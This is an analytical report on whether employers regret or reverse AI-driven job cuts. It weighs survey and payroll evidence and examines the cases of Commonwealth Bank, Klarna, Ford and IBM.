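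Orgvue's two surveys suggest that American employers regret AI cuts more often than they reverse them, since 62% of leaders expressed regret in early 2025 and 32% of organisations had rehired by September. The surveys are only loosely comparable, because senior leaders in many departments answered one and human resources managers answered the other. A gap in this direction still makes sense, because an employer may regret a cut but lack the money to undo it, or may have found another way to get the work done.

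The "roughly a third" that TechSpot reported can describe rehiring in some surveys, but it is too low for rehiring and regret combined. If 55% of employers regret their cuts, the share that either rehired or regretted the cuts must be at least 55%.

Orgvue's annual survey does not show whether regret has since grown. The next edition, *Human-first, machine enhanced* (2026), contains no rate for regret or rehiring. It reports that 35% of AI projects had failed and 43% remained in pilot, but these figures do not measure whether employers had dismissed anyone because of AI. Orgvue also warns that comparisons between years are only "directional" where it changed the questions. It gives the sample as 1,163 leaders, the same number as in 2025, but also says that sample sizes differed from year to year.

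Careerminds' figure for regret is much higher, but it is much weaker evidence. CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* (2026), published in July, apparently describes the February survey. The "9 in 10" includes everyone who would not repeat their layoffs in exactly the same way. Only 41.2% said they would definitely approach them differently. Another 50.3% would make selective changes, such as choosing other roles to cut, and 8.4% would change nothing.

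Wanting to change something is very weak evidence of regret. In the same survey, 21.4% said AI had fully replaced the roles with no operational problems. If the same people answered both questions, at least 13% reported this outcome but would still have done something differently, and the headline figure includes them among those who regret the layoffs. Only 12.3% told Careerminds that the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved. The 41.2% figure is a more reasonable measure of regret and is lower than Orgvue's 55%.

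### Is Forrester's 55% a second finding?

Many articles credit Forrester with finding that 55% of employers regret laying people off for AI. Stan did so in August, alongside Forrester's forecast. Recruiting News Network wrote that the figure came from Forrester's own "survey of leaders". If so, two separate surveys have found the same figure, which would make it more credible.

The 55% figure more likely comes from Orgvue than from Forrester. Orgvue reported 55% in April 2025, six months before Forrester published its predictions, and both figures are for employers that had laid people off because of AI. Two independent surveys could have found the same percentage by coincidence. Forrester does not include the figure in its public summary.

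The articles that repeat it do not trace it to a survey either. *Why 55% of Employers Now Regret AI-Driven Layoffs*, published by Harver, which sells tests for job applicants, cites a Computerworld article about Forrester's analysis. It gives no sample size, survey date or survey question, and does not mention Orgvue. Forrester may have run its own survey, since it does poll business leaders, but until someone identifies one, the Forrester and Orgvue figures can't be counted as separate evidence.

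If Forrester did use Orgvue's figure, its forecast is also less independent of Orgvue's survey than it appears. Thubron, for example, cited Orgvue's 55% and Forrester's forecast as two signs that executives were losing faith in replacing people with AI, but the forecast would be based partly on the survey.

### How far can the answers be trusted?

These surveys all rely on what managers report about their employers, and no outsider checked the answers against staff records. Orgvue questioned the leaders in its survey online and promised them anonymity. Careerminds collected 600 answers in three days, which suggests that it too used an online panel, a group of people who sign up to take surveys, usually for a small reward. Panel companies can't easily confirm that someone is a senior executive, and people who join panels may differ from those who don't. The margins of error above assume random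 samples, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Even honest managers may not know enough to answer accurately. Orgvue surveyed heads of finance, research, engineering and marketing as well as human resources, and a head of research may know little about layoffs in the call centre. Its rehiring survey included junior human resources managers, who may know that a department is hiring but not why the company cut the jobs. Two managers at the same company could also give opposite answers, although the headlines count each manager as a separate employer.

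Memory can distort the results in either direction. A manager may forget a vacancy that the company quietly refilled, or may describe ordinary hiring as correcting a mistake because the survey suggested it. In the Canadian survey, one of the most common reasons for restoring jobs was business growth, which could have happened even if the software had worked perfectly.

Robert Half's rate is probably higher because it surveyed hiring managers. They are easier to find at organisations that are still recruiting, so the survey may have missed employers that cut jobs and then froze recruitment. The sample also included businesses with as few as ten employees, and a manager at one of them counted as much as a manager at a large bank.

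The sponsors all gain from the answers they reported. Robert Half used its results to promote its recruiting services, and added that 67% of managers were more likely to turn to a staffing firm for help with AI-related hiring. Orgvue sells workforce planning software, and one of its executives called the rehiring in its survey "a workforce intelligence problem". Careerminds ended its report by recommending its own planning tool, Workforce Intelligence. These interests are more likely to affect the questions and headlines than to lead a company to invent answers, which makes the missing questionnaires a greater problem.

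The surveys nevertheless make it unlikely that reversals are limited to the few companies in the news. Even if half of the managers who reported a reversal to Robert Half were mistaken or had only hired for growth, about one in six of those who cut jobs would still have brought work back to people. But on the narrow reading, roughly two thirds of the employers that cut jobs in the Robert Half and Orgvue surveys reported no rehiring, even though both sponsors had reason to look for it.

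These surveys came before a large share of AI job cuts, and many of the employers they covered had had little time to change their minds. Orgvue asked about rehiring in September 2025, before AI layoffs had become common, and Robert Half's study dates from April 2026. Challenger has counted about 93,000 AI-attributed job cuts announced since the start of May, 44% of all it has recorded since 2023.

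## What do workers and payroll records show?

Workers' answers and payroll records can be used to check the surveys of employers. In a survey published in October 2026, almost one in five American workers said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had then asked them back. That share is far too high to be believable. In payroll records from large companies, about one in twenty laid-off workers returned to the same employer, but the records don't show which layoffs involved AI.

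### SHL's survey of workers

SHL, a British company that sells tests for job applicants and staff, calls it "AI rebounding" when an employer replaces someone with AI and later asks them to return. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), SHL commissioned the research firm Propeller Insights to survey 2,036 employed adults online in June and July 2026. Of the 1,029 Americans, 19% said this had happened to them, as did 13% of the 1,007 people in the United Kingdom. Among workers aged 18 to 24, the figure was 24%.

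Some headlines apply the American figure to the wrong group. Hong (2026), in *‘AI rebounding’*, correctly reported it as 19.1% of American respondents, but the article's headline refers to nearly 20% of "U.S. workers replaced by AI". Edison, in *The AI Layoff Experiment Is Backfiring*, made the same mistake. Hong also gave a combined figure of 16% for both countries, which matches the average of the two national figures across all 2,036 respondents.

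In the headline version, employers asked back about one in five of the workers they had replaced. In SHL's version, they replaced and then asked back about one in five of all American workers, a much larger group.

SHL also counted invitations to return, so a worker who turned the offer down would still be in the 19%. Canadian HR Reporter's *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (2026) described these invitations as returns, writing that 24% of younger workers "have been rebounded" and defining the term as going back to the same job. SHL surveyed only people with jobs, which left out anyone still out of work after AI replaced them, so the survey can't show what share of replaced workers receive an offer.

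### Could employers have asked 30 million people back?

SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, equates 5.1% of US wage and salary jobs with 7.9 million, so the total is about 155 million. If 19.1% of those workers had been through what SHL describes, that would be almost 30 million people. Challenger counted about 185,000 announced job cuts attributed to AI from 2023 to the end of July 2026, when SHL finished its survey, so the estimate based on SHL's survey is 160 times as high. Even if employers had asked back every person in Challenger's count, a random sample of 1,029 workers would include about one of them, while SHL found about 197.

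Challenger's count covers only announced cuts, so it misses most layoffs. In *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, published by the polling company Gallup, James and Pendell cite an official figure of 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026, a rate of almost 23 million a year. Employers announced only 1.2 million cuts in 2025, or perhaps one layoff in twenty.

A more generous estimate assumes that AI caused the same share of all layoffs as of announced ones, which employers put at 4.5% in 2025 and 24% in the first seven months of 2026. At 1.9 million layoffs a month, that gives about 4.2 million AI layoffs. This is probably much too high, since the official monthly figure includes people dismissed for misconduct and staff let go by small shops and restaurants. Even if all 4.2 million workers had received an offer to return, SHL's figure of 30 million would still be seven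 times as large. American employers take about 16 months to make 30 million layoffs and discharges for all reasons.

Other surveys also make SHL's finding that 19% of workers had lost a job to AI and then been wanted back implausible. James and Pendell report that about 21% of American employees said in early 2026 that their employer was reducing its workforce for any reason. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that only 14% of respondents to the firm's 2026 survey said AI had reduced their organisation's workforce.

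In *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*, an Associated Press article published by KSL, SHL executive Lucy Beaumont suggested that many reversals are hidden. She said companies don't always announce them because shareholders may have liked the cuts. This could explain why so few reversals become public. It can't explain SHL's number, because employers can only reverse layoffs they have made, and official statistics include layoffs that companies don't announce.

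More likely, many respondents understood the question loosely. If an employer gave some of a worker's tasks to a chatbot, moved the worker to another team and later moved them back, the worker could reasonably answer yes, even though the employer had cut no job. SHL published the results in a report called *Talent Mobility at Work 2026*, so the survey may well have also asked about moves within companies, which would have encouraged this reading. Workers also don't always know why they lost a job, so some may have wrongly blamed AI.

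Careless answers probably added to the total. When an experience is rare, a few people answering at random can easily outnumber those who have had it. If 10% of the American respondents had answered at random and half of those had picked "yes", SHL would have recorded about 50 false cases. But carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the whole 19%, because about 38% of the respondents would have had to answer at random.

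Propeller Insights may also have reached too many people in jobs where employers use AI heavily, such as customer service and technology, but the sample would have to be extremely unrepresentative to explain the gap by itself. Chance can't explain it, because CNBC gave the margin of error as 5%, and even a true figure of 14% would represent almost 22 million Americans.

SHL's other figures add to the doubt. Across both countries, 52% of respondents had experienced AI rebounding, knew someone who had, or had heard about it. If 16% of workers had experienced it, and each respondent knew the recent job history of five other workers, about 65% should have experienced it or known someone who had. The expected share would be lower if the cases were concentrated in a few companies, but the 52% also includes people who had only heard of the idea.

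The age pattern is also odd. *Recall over the Life Cycle* (2022), an economics paper on laid-off workers who return to their employers, found that older workers are more likely to return, whereas SHL's youngest respondents reported the most offers. AI layoffs could differ from others because they may fall more heavily on junior staff. But the high rate could also mean that younger respondents answered less carefully, since they have had only a few years in which to lose a job and be asked back.

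SHL's survey therefore can't be used to estimate how many workers employers have asked back, though it probably shows that they have asked some. The same problem affects its findings on the pay and guarantees that returning workers want, because many respondents may never have lost a job to AI.

### Visier's payroll records

Visier, which sells software for analysing workforce data, has better evidence on actual returns. It examined the employment records of 2.4 million people, including those who were not laid off, at 142 large organisations around the world. According to Visier's *Layoff Boomerangs*, 5.3% of laid-off employees later returned to the same employer.

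Returning employees came back after just under six months on average, and most were back within ten months. High performers returned at more than twice the rate of other staff. Managers returned at a 68% higher rate than employees who managed no one, and people with 10 to 15 years at the company returned at a 42% higher rate than those with shorter or longer service. These groups are very different from SHL's 18- to 24-year-olds.

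Visier's figure counts rehires in the strict sense, and it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But Visier did not separate layoffs by cause, so an employee who lost a job in a merger counts the same as one replaced by a chatbot.

Most of the records also come from before the wave of AI layoffs. Visier used data from 2018 to 2024 and counted returns within 15 months of a layoff, according to Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back*, a summary of a Business Insider report. Only about 17,000, or 8%, of the AI-attributed cuts that Challenger had counted by the end of November 2026 came before 2025.

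Axios reported in November 2025 that the rehiring rate had been fairly stable since 2018 but had recently risen. Andrea Derler, a researcher at Visier, said it was hard to tell why because the data are backward-looking. TechSpot's *New data shows companies are rehiring former employees* was less cautious and presented the rise as a sign that automation was not replacing workers on the scale some executives had expected. People Matters' *Just 5% of firms profit from AI* went further and described the returning employees as people companies had "laid off for AI", though Visier's records can't show that.

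Even a change in the overall rate would be weak evidence about AI layoffs. Suppose that 4.5% of laid-off workers lost their jobs to AI, in line with Challenger's figure for 2025, and that they returned at twice the normal rate. The overall rate would rise only from 5.3% to about 5.5%. A slightly better job market, or a few large companies rehiring after cutting too many jobs, could have the same effect.

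The records also miss much of what the employer surveys tried to measure. If a company refills a cut job with someone new, Visier's rehiring rate doesn't change. Workers who return through an outside agency may not appear either, since they would be on the agency's payroll. A low rehiring rate is therefore compatible with the high rate of refilled roles that Careerminds reported.

### How often do laid-off workers normally return?

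Laid-off workers returned to their old employers long before companies used AI to explain job cuts. Economists call this a recall. They call a layoff temporary if the employer gives the worker a return date or a reason to expect to return, as a car plant might when it closes for a few weeks. Otherwise the layoff is permanent, though the employer may still recall the worker.

The economists Fujita and Moscarini measured how often unemployed workers in the United States return to their previous employer. They used four rounds of the Survey of Income and Program Participation, a government survey that follows the same people over several years. The rounds began between 1996 and 2008. Just over 40% of workers who went from a job into unemployment later returned to the same employer. Among those who found work again, the rate was about 85% to 87% after temporary layoffs and 17% to 23% after permanent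 separations. The share of all permanently separated workers who returned must be somewhat lower, because it also counts those who did not find work.

| Source | Workers covered | Share who returned to the same employer |
|---|---|---|
| Visier | Laid-off employees of 142 large organisations worldwide | 5.3% within 15 months |
| Fujita and Moscarini | US workers who became unemployed | 40% to 42% |
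| Fujita and Moscarini | US workers on temporary layoff who found work again | 85% to 87% |
| Fujita and Moscarini | US workers permanently separated who found work again | 17% to 23% |

Visier's rate is much lower than even the rate for permanent separations, probably because the two groups of workers differ. Visier included people who went straight to a job elsewhere, while Fujita and Moscarini followed only those who became unemployed. Their survey also covered small businesses and seasonal work, where employers may be more likely to take back people they know. Nekoei and Weber found in *Seven Facts About Temporary Layoffs* that firms and industries that use temporary layoffs more are also more likely to recall workers they had let go permanently. A software company's normal rate may therefore be far below a builder's.

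Rates also differ by country. Leenders found recall rates of 33% to 61% in German data, before limiting the sample to workers displaced by their employers. Leenders also notes that studies of job loss often exclude recalled workers, and that one excluded anyone who returned to the same employer within ten years. These omissions may be one reason such returns seem more surprising than they are.

A rehiring rate is weak evidence about AI unless there is a normal rate to compare it with. Suppose a bank lays off 1,000 people, names AI as the reason, and has rehired 50 of them a year later. At Visier's average rate, the bank would have rehired about 53 whatever the reason for the layoffs, so the 50 rehires would not by themselves show that the software had failed, though they could easily be reported that way. Only a return rate clearly above that of similar layoffs at similar companies would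 suggest that AI cuts are unusually likely to fail, and no one has yet published such a comparison.

Headlines about SHL's survey wrongly said that employers had asked back 19% of the workers they replaced with AI. Even if that were true, it would hardly be a sign of something new, because a similar share of permanently separated Americans returned to their old employers in Fujita and Moscarini's data. The two figures are only roughly comparable, since not everyone who is asked back returns.

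Gartner's forecast that employers will rehire 30% of the employees replaced by AI by 2029 looks much bolder by this standard. SmarterArticles reports that Gartner analyst Tori Paulman put the figure closer to 40% for large enterprises, which is more than seven times the rate Visier found at large organisations. Gartner's forecast covers a longer period than Visier's 15 months, but most of the returns Visier recorded came within ten months, so the extra time would probably account for only part of the difference.

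Employers also refill many jobs after ordinary layoffs. In a survey of human resources leaders reported by AZ Big Media, a business publisher in Arizona, 35% said their company had brought back 26% to 50% of the roles it cut within twelve months, and another 12% had brought back 51% to 75%. About half of the companies had restored more than a quarter of the jobs, with no mention of AI as the cause. Careerminds' figure for AI-led layoffs was 68%. If the two surveys are comparable, companies are about 20 percentage points more likely to reverse AI cuts than other cuts, and most of the refilling Careerminds found would have happened after any layoff.

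## What happened at the companies cited as examples?

Articles about employers that regret AI layoffs often cite Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Klarna, Ford and IBM. Only Commonwealth Bank clearly cut jobs because of AI and then restored them. It reversed the cuts less than a month after announcing them. Klarna took on a few human customer service agents while its workforce kept shrinking. Ford hired experienced engineers after its automated quality checks disappointed, but there is no good evidence that it had laid any of them off because of AI. IBM plans to hire more junior staff for jobs it has redesigned around AI.

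### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In June 2025 the bank put a "voice bot" on its customer enquiries line. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot worked out what each caller wanted and passed the call to a specialist where necessary. The bank said the bot also handled simple queries automatically. In late July the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service roles. The Finance Sector Union's *Voice bot to replace CBA jobs* said the 45 were among 90 roles being cut and called them the first jobs lost as a direct result of AI.

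The bank justified the cut by saying that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union complained in *We're disputing CBA's anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work* that the bank had given no evidence for this number. Even if it was correct, it looks too small to justify the cut. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls take 333 hours, which is about nine people's work at 38 hours a week. For 2,000 calls to occupy 45 people, each call would have to take about 51 minutes of paid time. Agents do other work between calls, and the bot may have shortened the calls it passed on, but these effects would have had to be large to make up the difference.

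Staff said calls were in fact increasing. The Finance Sector Union reported in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and the bank withdrew the cuts in August, a few days before a scheduled hearing.

The bank said its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were therefore not redundant, according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*. It apologised to the 45 employees. The union was more specific, saying managers had admitted they had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months. In these explanations, neither the bank nor the union said that the bot broke down or gave callers wrong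 answers. The bank seems to have misjudged how much work the bot would leave for people.

The union's account is more convincing than the People Matters report that calls rose again after the job cuts, which implies that the bank had coped until the staff were gone. If managers failed to foresee that an increase would continue, the increase had already begun when they decided on the cuts.

The union and iTnews described the software as a voice bot on the telephone line, while ITPro and People Matters described it as a chatbot called Bumblebee. These may be the same system or two separate ones.

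All 45 employees could stay, move to another job at the bank or leave with a payment. For those who stayed, this was strictly a cancelled layoff rather than a rehire. iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* described the roles as having been "under review" for three weeks, although the bank had already told at least some of the staff that they were redundant.

It is unclear how many stayed. Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked at the bank for 25 years and spent the last few teaching Bumblebee how to respond to customers, confronted the bank's executives at that year's annual general meeting. SBS's *Kathryn lost her banking job to a chatbot* reports that she told them not all the jobs offered back were the ones people had lost. The bank had told HRD that staff could continue in their current roles. Both statements could be true of different people. Someone who answered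 calls still had a role to continue in, but Sullivan may not have, because her work on the chatbot's scripts was finishing. People Matters reported that many of the 45, including Sullivan, either received no suitable offer or declined one, but gave no number.

The bank therefore reversed its decision on all 45 roles, but fewer than 45 people may have kept their jobs. The 45 roles made up less than 2% of the bank's contact centre staff, which Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, put at 2,400. When the bank announced the cut, it had about 220 open frontline roles in its retail business.

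Commonwealth Bank continued to cut jobs elsewhere. According to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026), the union counted more than 1,000 cuts between January and September 2026, over 20 times the number of jobs the bank had restored a year earlier. The bank said more than 500 of the people affected had moved into other roles. It attributed the September cuts to "structural and operational" changes, so not all of the cuts should be counted as AI job cuts.

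### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, stopped hiring in September 2023. In February 2024 it announced that a chatbot it had built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In the year to August 2024, its active positions fell from about 5,000 to about 3,800. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in The Star's *Sweden's Klarna says AI chatbots help shrink headcount* (2024) that almost all of the reduction came from people leaving without being replaced.

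The 700 figure is an estimate of workload, though many readers have taken it for the number of people dismissed. According to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, the chatbot handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of the company's chats. That is roughly 3,300 chats for each of 700 people, or about one every three minutes of an eight-hour working day. Klarna also said the chatbot had cut the average time to resolve a query from 11 minutes to two. An agent who spent 11 minutes on each chat could keep that pace only by handling three or four at once. Under other assumptions about how people work, 2.3 million chats could require far more than 700 agents.

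Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* reported that Klarna laid off about 700 employees in 2022 "to make way for the new technology". Klarna later said its chatbot did the work of 700 agents, but the layoffs came more than a year before the chatbot. A likelier reason for them is the fall in Klarna's valuation, from $45.6 billion in 2021 to $6.7 billion in 2022.

Most of the people whose work the chatbot took over had never been on Klarna's payroll. Klarna outsources customer service, as Fortune (2024) noted when the company was promoting its savings. According to the trade publication Customer Experience Dive, Siemiatkowski later said on a podcast that Klarna had simply stopped using some outsourced agents, who moved on to other work at the companies that employed them, and that "nobody lost their job". He was describing other companies' staff, and he had an interest in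 saying this, since he also recalled that the announcement had made people angry. If he was right about who employed the agents, Klarna could not, strictly speaking, have rehired them.

Siemiatkowski began to change his message in May 2025. He told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost, resulting in "lower quality" (*Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, The Star, 2025). He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. In September he told Reuters that the company had "over indexed a little bit" and had spent six months correcting course (*Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots*, 2025).

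His admission was about service, and he did not say that the chatbot had failed at the simple questions it mostly received, such as whether a customer had paid. On the podcast he compared the chatbot to factory-made furniture, which is cheap and available to everyone, and described talking to a person as a "VIP experience".

Klarna began its correction by testing what Siemiatkowski called "an Uber type of setup", in which agents log in from home and work when they choose. In May 2025 two agents had started. He hoped to recruit students, people in rural areas and enthusiastic customers. He later said that customers were very satisfied with the new agents, but did not say how many agents there were.

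Even if the scheme has grown a great deal, it may not be taking work back from the chatbot. Siemiatkowski said that the new agents would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" whom Klarna still hired through outsourcing companies, so people would be replacing other people on different terms. Klarna had therefore never handed all of its customer service to AI, although some accounts of the reversal imply that it had. When Klarna announced the pilot, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer service agents, and was "very much still AI-first".

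The company's accounts support the spokesperson's statement. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, which covers its main banking company and subsidiaries, lists 2,795 employees at the end of 2025, the year of the supposed reversal, down 18% from 3,422 a year earlier. Since 740 employees left during the year, Klarna must have hired only about 110 to 170 people across all roles, depending on which of the report's two figures for the start of the year is right. The report lists no employees without guaranteed hours, so its count must exclude the agents who log in when they choose.

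| Date | Klarna's workforce | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | About 5,000 active positions | The Star |
| August 2024 | About 3,800 active positions | The Star |
| End of 2024 | 3,422 employees, excluding consultants | Klarna |
| May 2025 | About 3,000 | The Star |
| End of 2025 | 2,795 employees, excluding consultants | Klarna |
| 2030 (forecast) | Under 2,000 | Customer Experience Dive |

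The figures differ slightly in what they include, but they all show the same trend. City AM's *Klarna swings back to profit after delivering second $1bn quarter* reported that by early 2026 Klarna had half as many staff as at the start of 2022. Its chatbot was also doing more. Sacra estimated that in early 2026 it did the work of more than 850 agents, compared with 700 two years earlier.

### Ford

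In June 2026 many outlets reported that Ford had rehired 350 engineers after AI performed poorly. The story came from Ford executives. According to a more careful report in Fortune (2026), Ford had hired 350 veteran engineers, or "gray beards", over the previous three years, including former employees and people from its suppliers. Their job was to train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that did not work well.

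The hiring therefore began around mid-2023 and averaged fewer than 120 people a year. It was well under way before most American employers began citing AI as a reason for job cuts, and it did not result from a sudden change of mind in the summer of 2026.

Ford had hoped that software would catch faults in its vehicles. Its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, told Bloomberg that the company had relied more and more on "automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted, as quoted in Solis's *Ford Values Human Expertise Over Machines*. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality car. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough* added that some of the most experienced engineers had left before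 Ford could use their knowledge to improve the automated systems. Written requirements specify what a part must do, but an engineer who has worked on several generations of a car may also know how similar parts have failed. Ford's veteran engineers now look for such failures before a part reaches the factory.

The reports disagree about who the 350 were:

- GoAuto, an Australian motoring publication, wrote that Ford had "brought back, hired or promoted" about 350 engineers.
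- MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East described about 350 hires, "new or rehires".
- HRreview's *Ford rehires 350 engineers after AI fails to deliver* said that many were former employees and others came from suppliers.
- Moore (2026), in *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality*, wrote that Ford had rehired "some 300".

Only the engineers Ford brought back count as rehires, since those from suppliers were new to the company and anyone it promoted had never left. The published accounts do not divide the 350 among these groups, so the best available answer is that "many" were former staff. Moore's lower number could be a count of the rehires alone, but it could equally be a loose rounding of the total.

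They also do not establish that Ford laid off any of these people because of AI. An engineer with decades of experience may have retired, taken a buyout, moved to a supplier or lost a job in an ordinary round of cuts. Motor1 said only that Ford "may have rehired employees who were let go in favor of using AI". Poon regretted that Ford had paid too little attention to the experience of its most knowledgeable engineers. A company can neglect experienced staff, and let them retire before they pass on what they know, even if it never replaces them with software.

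Ford has no reversal rate because there is no AI job cut to compare the 350 with. The case is better evidence that AI tools needed experienced people than that an employer regretted dismissing them.

HRreview reported that Ford rose from tenth place to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's Initial Quality Study, which counts the problems owners report in the first 90 days. The veterans probably helped, but they also improved the AI tools and trained younger engineers, so the ranking can't show how much of the gain came from human judgment alone. Motor1 suggested that the veterans' advantage over the software might be temporary, since they were teaching it to do the checks properly.

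### IBM

In February 2026 Nickle LaMoreaux, IBM's head of human resources, told a conference in New York that the company would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year. Tripling implies that IBM was already hiring some entry-level staff, but TechRadar's *IBM says it will actually start hiring entry-level human workers* contrasted the plan in its headline with "relying entirely on AI", as if the company had stopped.

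LaMoreaux said of the entry-level jobs of two or three years earlier that "AI can do most of them", and that IBM was therefore creating "totally different jobs", according to Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026). She did not say that AI had failed. According to Business Report's *IBM bets on young talent as AI reshapes the workforce*, for example, junior software developers would spend less time writing code and more time with clients, and junior human resources staff would step in when chatbots fell short.

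Her main reason for hiring was that a company that hires no beginners now will have few experienced staff to promote in several years. That would be true even if the software did everything IBM had hoped. Fortune (2026) quoted her prediction that the most successful companies three to five years from now would be those that "doubled down on entry-level hiring".

The claim that IBM reversed a cut mainly concerns its human resources department. In 2025 Information Age wrote that IBM "rehired staff after replacing much of its human resources division with AI". The article named no source and gave no number of people cut or rehired. Other versions cite a claim that IBM's human resources software settles about 94% of employees' requests, and attribute the rehiring to the remaining 6%.

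The share of requests that software handles is a poor measure of the share of jobs it can replace. Suppose employees send 9,400 simple questions that take a person three minutes each to answer, and 600 disputes or unusual cases that take an hour each. Software that settled only the simple questions would handle 94% of the requests but save 470 of 1,070 hours of work, or 44%. People would still be needed for the other 600 hours, and if IBM had kept enough staff for that work from the start, there would have been no reversal.

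At IBM, the closest thing to a reversal is the junior staff who step in when chatbots fall short. Some may do work that the company once expected software to handle. But few of the new hires could be rehires in the strict sense, because LaMoreaux's plan covers many departments and beginners are unlikely to be the people who lost human resources jobs a few years earlier.

The size of the plan is also unknown, because IBM declined to disclose hiring figures, according to PYMNTS's *IBM to Triple Entry-Level Hiring as AI Rewrites Junior Roles*. Tripling could mean an increase from 100 hires to 300 or from 2,000 to 6,000, and either would be compatible with cuts among older staff. Interview Query's *IBM's 2026 Entry-Level Hiring Push Defies the AI Layoff Narrative* reported that IBM had earlier signalled that AI could slow or pause its hiring. If so, the plan changes IBM's hiring policy rather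 than restoring jobs the company had cut.

### Which of the four are reversals?

Only Commonwealth Bank's case is a true reversal. Klarna's is partial, because it handed outsourced work to a chatbot and later hired some people for customer service, but the known number of hires is tiny and the chatbot's workload grew. The press misreported Ford and IBM as reversals. Both wanted more people alongside their AI, but neither company's statements describe restoring jobs it had cut because of AI.

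| Company | What it cut because of AI | Who came back or joined | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | 45 roles, announced in July 2025 | All 45 employees could stay, but the number who did is unknown | True reversal |
| Klarna | Outsourced work that it put at 700 agents | Two agents in May 2025, with no later count | Partial reversal |
| Ford | No AI job cut established | About 350 engineers hired, promoted or brought back over three years | Misreported |
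| IBM | Unsourced reports of human resources cuts | A plan to triple US entry-level hiring in 2026, with no figures | Misreported |

Klarna would arguably count towards Gartner's forecast that half of companies will rehire by 2027, even if its pilot had never grown beyond two agents, because it credited AI with shrinking its workforce and then took on people for similar work under a new arrangement. Commonwealth Bank probably would not count, because it let people keep their existing roles and hired no one under a new title. It fits Gartner's earlier forecast about companies that abandon planned cuts, provided that 45 jobs in a contact centre workforce of 2,400 is a large enough cut to qualify.

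## Why did employers bring the work back to people?

Employers usually had several reasons for bringing work back to people. Staff still had to handle the harder cases and check the software's output, and some customers wanted to deal with a person. Dismissed employees had also known things that nobody had written down. Many employers had cut jobs before studying the work. Others restored jobs because business had grown, which is not evidence that the software had failed.

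### The reasons managers gave

Robert Half asked hiring managers in the United States and Canada why they had restored jobs they cut after adopting AI. TechSpot reported three of the American answers, and HRD listed eight Canadian ones.

| Reason for restoring jobs | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| AI needed more human oversight or quality control than expected | 38% | 38% |
| Business demand increased | Not given | 38% |
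| The job involved managing relationships, which AI could not do | Not given | 37% |
| Teams had not fully or consistently adopted the AI tools | Not given | 37% |
| The job required institutional knowledge | About 40% | 36% |
| Productivity gains were smaller than expected | 35% | 35% |
| Risk or compliance concerns arose | Not given | 35% |
| Remaining staff were overworked or burnt out | Not given | 33% |

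The American percentages are probably shares of the managers who had restored jobs, although TechSpot presented them as shares of all 2,000 managers surveyed. If only about 30% of those surveyed had restored jobs, 40% could not have given a reason for doing so.

The Canadian percentages add up to 289%, so the average manager chose almost three reasons. The order of the reasons means little, because the most and least common are only five points apart and the margin of error is probably larger than that. If 300 of the 1,365 Canadian managers had cut jobs, only about 100 would have restored any, and each percentage would have a margin of error of about nine points.

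Several of the reasons employers brought work back to people, including rising demand, have little to do with what AI can do. Uneven adoption of AI is a management problem, and overwork among the remaining staff may mean only that the employer cut too many jobs.

Careerminds' survey also suggests that the software did not fail outright. In it, 21.4% of respondents said AI had fully replaced the roles with no operational problems, and another 66.1% said it had successfully replaced some of them, so 87.5% reported at least partial success. Yet about 68% of companies had refilled at least a quarter of the roles they cut. If both results cover the same companies, at least 56% had replaced some roles successfully and still refilled a quarter or more.

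### The work that software leaves

Economists often analyse a job as a set of tasks. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence (2025)* explains that, in this framework, automation moves tasks from workers to machines. The few tasks that remain can take up a disproportionately large share of the time, as in the IBM example.

Suppose a company has 100 agents answering 1,000 customer requests a day, and it installs software that settles 90% of them. The remaining 100 requests are the difficult ones, and each takes three times as long as the old average. Together they take as much time as 300 average requests, which is enough work for 30 agents. If the company laid off 90 agents because the software could settle 90% of the requests, it now has to hire 20 people, even though the software worked as expected.

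*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work (2026)*, a theoretical paper, argues that the gain from automating one step also depends on whether AI can do the steps next to it. Suppose an insurance clerk reads a claim, decides whether to pay it and writes to the customer. If software does the reading and writing but a person decides, that person still has to read at least part of the claim. The software has taken over two of the three tasks but may save much less than two thirds of the time.

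Companies often overlook what employees do beyond their job descriptions, according to Betsy Summers, a Forrester analyst quoted in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts* (Bussewitz, 2026). Her examples included sensing other people's moods, holding impromptu meetings and building trust within a team.

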